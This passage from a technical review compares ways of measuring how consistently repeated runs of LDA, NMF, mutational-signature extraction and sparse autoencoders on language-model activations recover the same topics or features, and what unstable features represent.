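The lists share five of their 15 distinct words, so the Jaccard index is 0.33. Most readers would label both topics "sport", although the second leans towards New York's baseball and basketball teams. The index falls quickly, since two ten-word lists that differ in one word score 9/11, or 0.82.

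The Jaccard index ignores word order. Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018), in *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, therefore recommend rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to the top of the list. If A_d is the share of the first d words that the lists have in common, then for ten-word lists

RBO = (1 − p) Σ_d p^(d−1) A_d + p¹⁰ A₁₀,

where d runs from 1 to 10 and p is usually 0.9. The two sports topics have an RBO of 0.65, about twice their Jaccard index, because the same three words lead both lists. Two lists with the same words in reverse order have a Jaccard index of 1 but an RBO of 0.51.

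One can also compare the topics' full probability distributions over the vocabulary. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

D = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

and 1 − √D serves as a similarity score between 0 and 1. The square root makes this score sensitive to small differences. If two topics agree exactly on 99% of their probability and put the last 1% on different words, D is 0.01 and the similarity is only 0.9.

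Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, compromise by computing a Jaccard index on only the words that each account for more than 1/500 of a topic's word assignments, which leaves about 100 words per topic. In their example, LDA assigned the word "election" 474 times to one topic and 8 times to another. The second topic's threshold is 8.9 assignments, so the word counts as a difference between the two topics.

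### Reporting the stability of each topic

Greene and colleagues (2014) used stability to choose the number of topics. As Rieger and colleagues describe the method, it uses the Hungarian algorithm to match each run's topics to those of a reference model, then averages the similarity over all topics and runs. The similarity between two matched topics is the average of Jaccard indices computed on their top word, their top two words and so on. Rieger and colleagues object that the score depends on the reference model, and that it is hard to know in advance which model is representative. The doubts about choosing K by stability in k-means also apply to this method.

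Mantyla and colleagues keep the number of topics fixed and score the stability of each topic. They ran LDA 20 times, with 20 topics, on 271,236 commit messages from the Firefox browser. They then grouped the 400 topics into 20 clusters and calculated the average RBO within each cluster.

The most stable topic, about changes that programmers had undone, had an RBO of 0.948, and the same five words led its word list in all 20 runs. The least stable had an RBO of 0.335, and its top words included "update", "add", "changes" and "support", which could describe almost any message. The unstable topic was also hard to interpret, as a user of these scores would hope, but this is one corpus, and the researchers judged interpretability themselves after seeing the scores.

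The clusters did not always contain one topic from each run. The least stable cluster had 18 topics. The cluster with median stability had more than 20, so at least one run must have contributed more than one topic to it. As with Icasso, users need to see each cluster's size next to its score.

### Picking the most typical run

Rieger and colleagues developed a measure called S-CLOP that penalizes such uneven clusters directly. They pool the topics from R runs with K topics each and build a tree by hierarchical clustering. An algorithm then cuts the tree into clusters that come as close as possible to having one topic from every run. A cluster g with tᵣ topics from run r has the disparity

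U(g) = (1/R) × Σᵣ |tᵣ − 1| × Σᵣ tᵣ.

This is 0 for a cluster with exactly one topic per run. With four runs, a topic on its own has a disparity of 0.75, and a cluster with two topics from every run has a disparity of 8, so the algorithm splits such clusters where the tree allows. The overall score is

S-CLOP = 1 − Σ U(g) / (K(R − 1)),

which is 1 if every cluster is complete and 0 if no topic has a partner. Four runs with 50 topics each on articles from *USA Today* gave 61 clusters with a total disparity of 25, out of a possible 150, so S-CLOP was 0.83.

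For two runs, if every cluster is either a matched pair or a single topic, S-CLOP is the share of topics that have a partner. But the algorithm sets no minimum similarity for partners, so two leftover topics with little in common still count as a perfect pair if the tree joins them first. Unrelated runs would therefore normally score above zero, and a value such as 0.83 is hard to judge without a null baseline.

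S-CLOP is mainly used to select a prototype, the run with the highest average similarity to all the others. LDAPrototype uses this method. Rieger and colleagues tested it by fitting 100 sets of 100 models to the *USA Today* articles and choosing a prototype from each set. The average similarity of ordinary runs to the others in their set was between 0.796 and 0.877. When prototypes were chosen from 50 runs, their average similarity to one another was between 0.862 and 0.895, and even choosing from 10 runs raised the range to 0.842–0.880. Two analysts will therefore agree more if each reports a prototype instead of a single run.

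That is a gain in reproducibility, but it doesn't show that the prototype is right, because a run counts as more typical when it shares an error with most other runs. The method can also hide a tie. If 60% of runs reach one solution and 40% reach another that fits equally well, the prototype will come from the larger group and the analyst will report nothing about the smaller one.

Roberts, Stewart and Tingley (2016), in *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data*, address this problem for social scientists. Their routines also start from a reference model, but they use it to examine how models from other starting values differ. In social science, topics are often only a step towards a finding, such as whether one party writes more about taxes than another. If the party difference has the same sign and a similar size in every good solution, some variation in the word lists matters little, but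 if it appears in only some of them, researchers should report that the finding depends on the solution.

### Combining runs

Belford and colleagues merge many runs into one model, using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) instead of LDA. NMF approximates a table A of non-negative numbers as the product WH of two smaller non-negative tables. If A records how strongly each word features in each document, each row of H is a topic, and W gives each topic's weight in each document. The algorithm usually starts with random numbers in W and H and improves them until it reaches a local optimum.

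Their basic method runs NMF 100 times, stacks the resulting topics into one large matrix and applies NMF again to that matrix. A second version replaces the random starts with a fixed start calculated from the data, and varies the runs by leaving out a different tenth of the documents each time. The table gives the average Jaccard index between matched topics on two of their ten corpora.

| Method | New York Times, 1999 | 20 Newsgroups |
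|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| NMF, random starts | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| NMF, fixed start | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Combined runs, random starts | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Combined runs, fixed start and subsamples | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Even combinations of 100 runs differed noticeably from each other. The fixed start did better on most corpora. It scored below 1 on the newsgroup posts because the software approximates the starting values with a partly random method.

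As with the deterministic ICA algorithms, a score of 1.00 from a fixed start gives no information about the data. Belford and colleagues call this "redundant stability". They therefore also judge the combined models by how well they match human categories, and report an improvement on that measure.

### Runs that agree with one another more than with the truth

Magsarjav and colleagues used artificial documents with ten known topics to test whether stable topics are correct. They tried five kinds of topic, and for each kind they generated 50 corpora from the same true topics and fitted LDA to every corpus 50 times with different seeds.

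Two kinds of topic came from Dirichlet distributions with parameters of 0.0001 and 0.001, which concentrate each topic on very few words. For two other kinds, the vocabulary was arranged in a line, and each topic was a bell curve centred on its own section, with a standard deviation of 1 or 10 word positions. The wider curves overlap a lot. In the fifth kind, called uniform separable, the topics had no words in common.

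For each corpus, the researchers calculated the mean m and the variance v of the similarity scores. Their measure averages the distance from the ideal point, where the mean is 1 and the variance is 0, over the t corpora:

Instability = (1/t) Σᵢ √((mᵢ − 1)² + vᵢ²)

They computed it once with similarities between the fitted and true topics, to measure recovery, and once with similarities between the first run's topics and those from the other 49 runs, to measure repeatability.

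The variance has very little influence on the result. If every run has a similarity of 0.8, the instability is 0.200. If half the runs have a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the mean is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.04 and the instability is 0.204. The two cases are very different for an analyst, because a single run in the second has an even chance of being perfect, yet their instability is almost the same. The measure is therefore best read as one minus the average similarity.

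The table shows which instability was lower in each condition, and so whether the runs were closer to one another or to the truth.

| True topics | Full distributions (Jensen–Shannon) | Top ten words (Jaccard) | Top ten words in order (RBO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dirichlet, 0.0001** | One another | One another, by a wide margin | One another |
| **Dirichlet, 0.001** | One another | One another, by a wide margin | One another |
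| **Bell curve, narrow** | One another | One another, by a small margin | About equal |
| **Bell curve, wide** | One another | One another, by a wide margin | One another |
| **Uniform separable** | One another | The truth, slightly (both near perfect) | The truth |

When compared by their full distributions, the runs were much closer to one another than to the truth in all five conditions. LDA did recover the separable topics almost perfectly when only the top words were compared. An analyst who only wants to label well-separated themes can therefore trust stable word lists more than stable probabilities.

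Part of the gap between repeatability and recovery would exist even with a perfect optimizer. All 50 runs on a corpus use the same documents, whose word frequencies differ by chance from the true probabilities, so every run has the same sampling error. The runs also share prior settings, which pull their estimates in the same direction. The Jensen–Shannon score magnifies such small errors. Some of the poor recovery of top words in the Dirichlet topics may not matter. If the Dirichlet parameter is 0.0001 and the vocabulary has 1,000 words, a topic's most probable word has over 90% of the probability on average, so the other nine of its top ten words are there almost by chance.

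The result shows that agreement between restarts can't measure how far the estimates are from the truth, even when the data follow the model and the number of topics is correct. It doesn't show that LDA settled on ten wrong themes. Fitting LDA to new documents from the same source would reveal the sampling error, but not the influence of the shared prior.

Magsarjav and colleagues also varied the number of topics from 5 to 20. Repeatability generally showed a minimum, a plateau or some other change near the true number, ten. This change was sharp for separable topics and weakest for the wide bell curves. They compared repeatability with topic coherence, a popular score based on how often a topic's top words occur near one another. Coherence peaked at ten for separable topics but otherwise tended to peak below ten.

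On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from 20 discussion groups, the top words were most repeatable across runs at about 20 topics. The full distributions were most repeatable at the smallest number of topics tried, and coherence kept rising beyond 20. An analyst could therefore have justified three different numbers of topics, depending on which score they used.

### Consensus matrices and the cophenetic correlation

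Biologists use NMF on gene-expression data, where the components are groups of genes with related activity, often called metagenes. Brunet and colleagues proposed using restarts to choose the number of components. *bioNMF*, a paper on software that implements their method, describes it as an adaptation of consensus clustering. The method runs NMF with k components many times from random starts and assigns every sample to one of k clusters in each run. A consensus matrix then records the share of runs in which each pair of samples lands in the same cluster.

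The cophenetic correlation summarizes this matrix as a single number. Subtracting each entry from 1 gives a distance between two samples, and hierarchical clustering builds a tree from these distances. The cophenetic distance between two samples is the height at which the tree joins them. The cophenetic correlation is the correlation between these heights and the original distances, and it equals 1 for a perfectly stable result.

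*A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization* reports that Brunet and colleagues suggested choosing the smallest k at which the coefficient starts to fall. It also reports that 30 to 50 runs are considered enough for choosing k, although a standard NMF analysis usually involves several hundred random starts.

The cophenetic correlation can also equal 1 when the runs disagree badly. Suppose NMF with two components divides four samples into AB and CD in 60% of runs, AC and BD in 20%, and AD and BC in 20%. The consensus is 0.6 for the pairs AB and CD and 0.2 for all others. A tree can represent the corresponding distances (one minus the consensus) exactly, so the correlation is 1, even though two randomly chosen runs give the same grouping only 44% of the time. The correlation measures how well a tree fits the consensus matrix. Near-perfect stability produces a good fit, but unstable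 runs can too, so the matrix entries are worth checking as well.

*Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data* also objects to assigning each sample to the cluster of its strongest component. Two components can produce four types of sample if a sample can have neither, either or both, but this assignment reduces them to two clusters. The method then tests whether k components sort samples into k stable clusters, not whether the components themselves are stable.

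Consensus NMF avoids this problem by comparing components directly. It clusters the components from many runs, as Icasso does for ICA, and reports a typical or average one from each cluster. Some versions first discard components that resemble few others. This makes the reported components cleaner but removes evidence of disagreement between runs, so a user should check how many components were discarded.

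### An automatic rejection rule in cancer genomics

The software that extracts mutational signatures does not select a solution if repeated NMF runs disagree too much. Sunlight, tobacco smoke and faulty DNA repair each cause a characteristic mix of mutations. Researchers usually sort single-letter mutations into 96 types, according to which of six substitutions occurred and which letters were on either side. NMF then splits the counts from many tumours into signatures, each a distribution over the 96 types, and the number of mutations each signature contributed to each tumour.

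Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor*, describe SigProfilerExtractor, the standard tool for extracting mutational signatures. By default, it tries every number of signatures from 1 to 25 and runs NMF 100 times for each. It adds Poisson noise to the mutation counts before each run, so the runs combine restarts with a form of resampling. It then clusters the signatures, using the Hungarian algorithm to match those from different runs, and reports the centre of each cluster.

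A signature's stability is its average silhouette value, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance from one run's version of the signature to the other versions in its cluster, and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. A solution qualifies only if its signatures have an average stability of at least 0.80 and none falls below 0.2, according to *Comprehensive analysis of mutational signatures reveals distinct patterns and molecular processes*, a study of 27 childhood cancers. The software also considers how well each qualifying solution reconstructs the data.

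The 0.80 cutoff has remained in use. *Mutational signature distribution varies with DNA replication timing and strand asymmetry* already applied it with older code, and chose the number of signatures that gave the best combination of stability and reconstruction error. *FGFR4-associated APOBEC3 mutagenesis characterizes HER2-enriched subtype of human breast cancer* used the same cutoff with version 1.1.24 of SigProfilerExtractor but raised the number of runs to 500.

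The rule requires a high average silhouette but allows individual signatures to score much lower. A silhouette of 0.8 means that versions of a signature are five times closer to one another than to the nearest other signature. At 0.2, they are only 20% closer. A solution with nine signatures at 0.87 and one at 0.2 would pass, with an average of 0.803. When a solution fails, the software rejects all of it rather than removing the unstable signatures, then moves to a different number of signatures, so the researcher still gets a result.

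Islam and colleagues compared their tool, SigProfilerExtractor, with 13 others on simulated tumours, counting a signature as found if its cosine similarity with a true one was at least 0.90. With 5% noise, SigProfilerExtractor found 20% to 50% more true signatures than the other tools and produced a fifth as many false ones. It did almost as well when it selected the number of signatures automatically as when the researchers supplied the correct number. These results are good evidence that the whole procedure works, including the automatic selection. They don't isolate the effect of the stability cutoff, because the tools also differ in how they factorize the data.

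In *Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis*, Pancotti, Rollo and colleagues (2023) tested the same software on a harder case. They simulated tumours with 11 signatures from two groups of closely similar signatures, one of six and one of five. For each number of tumours, they generated ten data sets and ran NMF 30 times for each candidate solution. The stability and error figures are medians.

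| Tumours | Data sets with all 11 signatures found | Average stability | Lowest stability of any signature | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 of 10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 124 |
| 500 | 0 of 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 129 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 0 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 41 |
| 5,000 | 0 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 8 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 36 |

Stability was almost perfect when the software had the least data, even though it never found the right answer with that little data. It began to separate the signatures within each group only at 3,000 tumours, so the near-perfect scores came from solutions that merged similar signatures. High stability is misleading here in the same way as when k-means merges the same two of three groups in every run. The reconstruction error was a better clue, because it fell by about two thirds once the software started to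 separate the signatures.

The two evaluations conflict less than they seem to. Pancotti and colleagues count a data set as a failure if even one signature is missing, while Islam and colleagues give credit for each signature found. Sample size also matters. Researchers built the standard catalogue of signatures from 2,780 genomes, a number too small to recover all 11 signatures in this simulation. When the simulation included only the group of six or only the group of five, 200 tumours were enough in nine of ten data sets.

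The simulation also shows that the test's results depend heavily on the exact cutoff. With 3,000 or more tumours, average stability was 0.81, just above the minimum, which suggests that the software kept adding signatures until the rule stopped it. These solutions included the correct ones at 10,000 tumours. A cutoff of 0.85 would have rejected most of them and still accepted every typical solution from 200 or 500 tumours, all of which were wrong.

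## Sparse autoencoders: how much runs disagree

The software that extracts mutational signatures rejects a solution when repeated runs disagree too much. SAE researchers have no such rule. Across studies, the share of an SAE's features that reappear when it is retrained with a new seed ranges from under 2% to about 80%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how the studies match features, how long they train the SAEs and which settings they use.

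### The main measurements

The table compares three experiments with TopK SAEs. An MLP is a feedforward block in a language model, and the residual stream is the running total to which each block adds its output.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activations** | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | Pythia-160M, residual stream at layer 8 | GPT-2, residual stream at layer 7 |
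| **Dictionary size** | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| **Training tokens** | 8 billion | 500 million | 1 billion |
| **Runs** | 2, later 9 | 3 | 96 |
| **Matching** | One-to-one on encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | One-to-one on decoder, no cutoff | Nearest neighbour on decoder, cosine at least 0.7 |
| **Result** | 42% of features shared | Average similarity of about 0.80 | Average reappearance rate of about 0.75 |

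The three results are hard to compare because one is a share of features, one is an average cosine and one is an average share of runs. The average cosine can be partly converted into a share of features. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, 13,640 of 16,383 matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% of the features would count as shared with a cutoff of 0.7. Checking the encoders as well could only lower that figure.

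Song and colleagues also tested whether a low cosine means two features look different to a reader. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from the text that activated it most, then rated the similarity of the two explanations in each pair from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with cosines below about 0.11. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the difference is large.

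Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, to see whether the unmatched features would appear in other runs. About 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no match in the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of matching in each other run, only about 1% would remain unmatched (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So the features must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear, as in GPT-2, where most reappearance rates were close to 0 or 1. The unmatched share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. This suggests that some features would never have a match, although nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

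The 42% is uncertain. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported in an earlier post about the experiment that 53% of features were shared. The post and the paper describe the same model, dictionary size and cutoff, and give the same average similarities, 0.72 for pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agree and 0.33 for the rest. The paper doesn't explain why its figure is lower. The post explains the cutoff of 0.7, which excludes over 99% of the features for which the two matchings disagree.

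For the largest model that Paulo and Belrose tested, Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them.

A fourth study, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), roughly replicates the GPT-2 result. A feature counts as stable if it has a match above 0.7 in each of two other runs. With 64 active features, 57% of the features in their GPT-2 SAEs were stable. Gerasimov and colleagues, using a neighbouring layer and the same number of active features, found that 52% returned in at least 95% of other runs. In Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues also checked that matched features respond to the same text. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, against 0.03 or less for the second-best match.

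In three of these four studies, every run used the same text in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, and that nobody has confirmed that stable features remain stable when the order changes. SAEs trained independently by two laboratories may therefore agree less than these figures suggest.

### Frequent and rare features

More frequent features are more likely to reappear in another run, but the relationship is weaker than the extremes suggest. In the Pythia SAEs of Song and colleagues, average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent, though these two groups contain only 1% of the matched pairs. The three groups in between average 0.74, 0.84 and 0.89, and similarity varies more within each group than between their averages.

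Gerasimov and colleagues report that stable features in GPT-2 fired on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features in Pythia-70M were stable using only how often they fired. Given a random stable feature and a random unstable one, their classifier ranks the stable one higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fired most often tended to have a match in all eight other runs, and the rarest tended to have none. But many of the unmatched features fired more often than features that every run had learned. A pipeline that kept only frequent features would therefore discard some that every run learns and keep some that have no match.

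### Dictionary size, depth and training length

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries trained on the same Pythia activations overlapped less. Their Llama result fits this pattern but can't confirm it, because both the model and the dictionary size were different.

The results of Gerasimov and colleagues are more mixed. They trained SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Going from the smallest SAE to the largest raised the unstable share in five of the nine cases and lowered it in four. At layer 4 of GPT-2 it fell from 22% to 9%, while at layer 7 of Pythia it rose from 6% to 47%. The stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, which is closer to what Paulo and Belrose found.

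At layer 7 of Pythia, making the dictionary four times as large lowered the share of stable features from 51% to 32% but raised their number from about 8,400 to about 20,700. The larger dictionary is therefore better for collecting as many stable features as possible, while the smaller one is better for picking features at random from a single SAE.

Agreement between runs also varies with layer depth. With 16,384 features, the unstable share in GPT-2 was 22% at layer 4, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. In Gemma it fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers, and less in the early layers and the last one. Small differences in these comparisons mean little. For example, two tables by Gerasimov and colleagues include layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 features, and the stable share is 52% in one and 45% in the other.

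All of these groups found that longer training makes runs agree more. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell at first and then levelled off, dropping only from about 10% at 1 billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Unfinished training therefore explains some of the disagreement but probably not the last 8%, at least for this model and these settings.

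Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* measured how long agreement between seeds lags behind reconstruction in SAEs trained on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. Agreement between TopK dictionaries then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, 2.44 times the score of random dictionaries.

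### The number of active features

Allowing more features to be active at once makes TopK SAEs less reproducible. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing k from 32 to 80 raised the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8% and cut the stable share from 62% to 50%. Reconstruction improved, with the explained share of the activations' variance rising from 0.862 to 0.902, so a user who tunes k for reconstruction alone will tend to choose a less reproducible dictionary.

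The effect was far larger in the Pythia-70M SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained with 8,192 features each. The share of stable features was 64% at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256.

They tested three simple explanations for this collapse. The first was dead features, which never fire. These made up 69% of the dictionary at k = 256, compared with 0.2% and 1.4% at the lower settings. But only about 16% of the features that fired regularly were stable, so dead features aren't the main cause. The second was that a cutoff of 0.7 might be too strict when k is large. Calibrating the cutoff separately for each k raised the share of matching features at k = 256 to between 13% and 15%, still far below the 66% to 84% at the lower settings. The third was near-duplicate features, which were rare at every k.

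The model's width may also contribute to the collapse. Activations in Pythia-70M have 512 dimensions, so at k = 256 the SAE uses half as many features per input as there are dimensions, which is not very sparse. The spark condition in Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem requires every set of 2k dictionary columns to be linearly independent. This is impossible in 512 dimensions when k is above 256, so this SAE is exactly at the limit. No experiment has shown that this limit causes the collapse, and real SAEs don't meet the theorem's other conditions at smaller k either. But the limit is a reason to judge k relative to the width of the activations. For a model with several thousand dimensions, k = 256 may be reasonable.

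### The training recipe

Two studies of the same model, at similar values of k, found very different shares of features recurring across runs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with k between 40 and 320. Fewer than 10% of their features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, and under 2% passed the strict test on encoder and decoder. Lim and colleagues found matches in both other runs for 64% of features at k = 64.

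Jedryszek and Crook found an average similarity of at most 0.32 between the nearest features of different runs, not far above the about 0.18 expected for random dictionaries of that size. Lim and colleagues found 0.79. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionaries were twice as large, with 16,384 features, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. A difference in training length could explain it. Among features that matched in both other runs or in neither, Lim and colleagues found that 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion.

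Jedryszek and Crook then added a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. The share of live features that passed the strict test rose to about 35%, and the share with a decoder match rose to about 50%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the features. At k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so about 600 features passed the strict test, compared with at most about 330 before. The number of passing features therefore grew by a much smaller factor than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by shrinking the dictionary to a more suitable size, which they could test by training a small SAE without the penalty.

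In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, the share of features that matched across runs depended heavily on the definition of a match. They trained a ReLU SAE whose encoder and decoder started out aligned, and kept the decoder vectors at length one. Of its features, 48% had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7% passed the strict test. Without the aligned start and the fixed length, the share with a decoder match above 0.7 dropped to 3.6%.

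Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, force the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to equal one throughout training. Perfect reconstruction requires this value when an SAE has a single feature and no bias terms. In ordinary SAEs, many features have inner products near one, but a substantial minority have inner products near zero and tend to be harder to interpret. With the constraint, both ReLU and TopK SAEs agreed more across seeds, and reconstruction generally improved.

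Another approach replaces the encoder during training. An SAE's encoder computes each code in one step, which can miss the best code. The method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead searches for a good sparse code for every activation before each update of the dictionary. On vision and language models, its dictionaries and codes agreed substantially more across seeds than those of existing methods. The method also discourages similar features from firing together, so better codes may not be the only reason for the higher agreement.

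None of these changes affect the language model's activations, so an analyst can't use the original disagreement to measure how well the activations suit a sparse dictionary.

### Why studies rank ReLU and TopK SAEs differently

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 agreed more across runs than TopK SAEs did, and Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU far more stable on GPT-2. But Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent of seven SAE types, and ReLU the least consistent, on both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

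The table shows results for four types of SAE. In a JumpReLU SAE, each feature has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it. The GPT-2 columns compare SAEs with about 60 active features.

| SAE type | Similarity, Pythia-160M (Song and colleagues) | Similarity, Gemma-2 2B (Song and colleagues) | Stable / unstable, GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Explained variance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
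| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81% / 0.3% | 0.833 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 62% / 3.4% | 0.884 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% / 9.7% | 0.892 |
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52% / 9.8% | 0.892 |

**The agreement score.** Song and colleagues average the cosines, while the other two groups count matches above 0.7. This difference in scoring is unlikely to reverse the ranking. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs, and ReLU stayed ahead of TopK at all of them. A type of autoencoder that leads at every cutoff from 0 to 1 must also have the higher average cosine, because the average cosine equals the share of pairs above a cutoff, averaged over all those cutoffs. The matching rule can't explain the reversal either, since Paulo and Belrose used one-to-one matching, as Song and colleagues did, and still found ReLU ahead.

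Dead and rarely active features probably account for part of the conflict. Song and colleagues report that many features in their ReLU SAEs rarely or never fired, and that these lowered the score. A dead feature stops learning, so its direction should match nothing in another run. In the GPT-2 experiment, only 0.3% of the ReLU features were unstable, so hardly any can have been dead. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term that revives inactive features.

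The two groups' ReLU SAEs also differed in design. Gerasimov and colleagues fixed the length of the decoder vectors, while Song and colleagues let the length vary and multiplied each activation by it in the sparsity penalty. Brzozowski and Chung used the same penalty as Song and colleagues in their standard ReLU SAEs, and about 20% of the features died in dictionaries of 4,096 features.

A death rate of 20% would not fully explain the gap on Pythia. If a fifth of the features scored zero and the rest scored as well as TopK features, the average would be 0.65, but the ReLU SAEs scored 0.47. At least 42% of the dictionary would have to be dead to explain the whole gap. Recomputing the ReLU score on only the live features would test this directly, but none of these studies reports doing so.

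For each SAE type, Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels and reported the one with the highest agreement. On Pythia, this was the sparsest setting they tried for both types (k = 20 for TopK and the strongest penalty for ReLU), so either type might have scored higher with even sparser codes. On Gemma, both best settings were inside the range tried, and TopK still scored higher (0.79, against 0.57 for ReLU), so the limited range can't be the main reason TopK runs agree more.

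Choosing settings this way also means that the types may differ in sparsity. A low k makes TopK features more stable, but in GPT-2 the effect was too small to change the order of the types. Even at k = 32, only 62% of TopK features were stable.

On GPT-2, the ReLU SAEs were more stable than the TopK SAEs but explained less of the variance, so some of their advantage might come from solving an easier problem. The difference in stability is smaller between SAEs with similar reconstruction, but it doesn't disappear. A ReLU SAE with 91 active features explained 0.856 of the variance and had 76% stable features, while a TopK SAE with k = 32 explained 0.862 and had 62%. Greater stability doesn't always mean worse reconstruction. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features explained 0.902 of the variance, the same as TopK with k = 80, and had only a third as many unstable features. Song and colleagues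 saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and agreement in their experiments.

**The language model.** Both studies that favour ReLU compared the autoencoder types on GPT-2, while the study that favours TopK used Pythia and Gemma. In one study, JumpReLU's score rose from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma, so the model can affect the ranking, although the layer and dictionary size also changed. None of these studies compared ReLU and TopK on both GPT-2 and Pythia with the same training code.

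Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK might be less stable because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the input can push a feature out of the top k and drop its activation to zero. This may create more local optima, but they did not test the idea. Discontinuity is probably not the full explanation, because JumpReLU's activations also jump at the threshold and it was still more stable than TopK on GPT-2.

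The most likely explanation is that dead features and differences between the models both contribute, but this is a guess. Researchers could test it by training both ReLU and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and Pythia with one recipe, choosing settings with equal reconstruction error, and scoring only the live features. Until then, it is safer to say that a particular recipe is stable on a particular model than that ReLU or TopK SAEs are stable in general.

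## What the disagreeing features of sparse autoencoders are

Even the most stable of these recipes leaves some features that do not reappear when the SAE is retrained. Such a feature could be noise, a direction that reflects the random seed and little else. It could also be real structure in the model's activations that the other run failed to learn. Or both runs may have captured the same structure but divided it into features differently. An analyst can safely discard noise, but would lose real structure by discarding a feature that the other run missed.

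### How much the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much GPT-2 features contribute by switching them off. They set N randomly chosen stable features to zero and checked how well the SAE reconstructed the activations. Then they put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They did the same with 4N unstable features, because unstable features fire less often, and repeated each draw ten times. Switching off even a large number of unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and only modestly worsened the predictions, while switching off far fewer stable features did much more damage.

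On average, four unstable features together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature. The comparison therefore gave the unstable group a slight advantage, which makes its small effect more convincing. An average over random groups could still hide a few unstable features that matter a lot.

Vision models show a similar pattern. Li selected the features whose removal had nearly the same effect as removing their matches in each of the other four seeds. In two of the three settings, nine of the ten SAEs reconstructed more variance with these features than with any of 200 random sets of the same size.

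Stable and unstable GPT-2 features also respond to different kinds of text. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and its explanations of unstable features mostly described spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word. Stable features more often respond to constructions such as "so as to", or to a group of words with related meanings. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy on 100 test cases.

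A feature for words that begin with "Tor" is not very interesting, but it responds to something real in the text, so it isn't noise. Another experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues is further evidence that the disagreeing features aren't noise. They built a new SAE from features that had returned often in earlier runs, and during brief training some of these features drifted towards directions that return less often. Training mainly rewards better reconstruction, so those directions probably help with it. However, a dictionary built from the least reproducible features reconstructed worse, after the same brief training, than an SAE trained from random weights, so they are no substitute for the stable ones.

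These features may be unstable because they contribute little. If a feature hardly affects the loss, many alternatives to it give almost the same loss, and the seed can determine which one is learned.

### Well-explained features without a match

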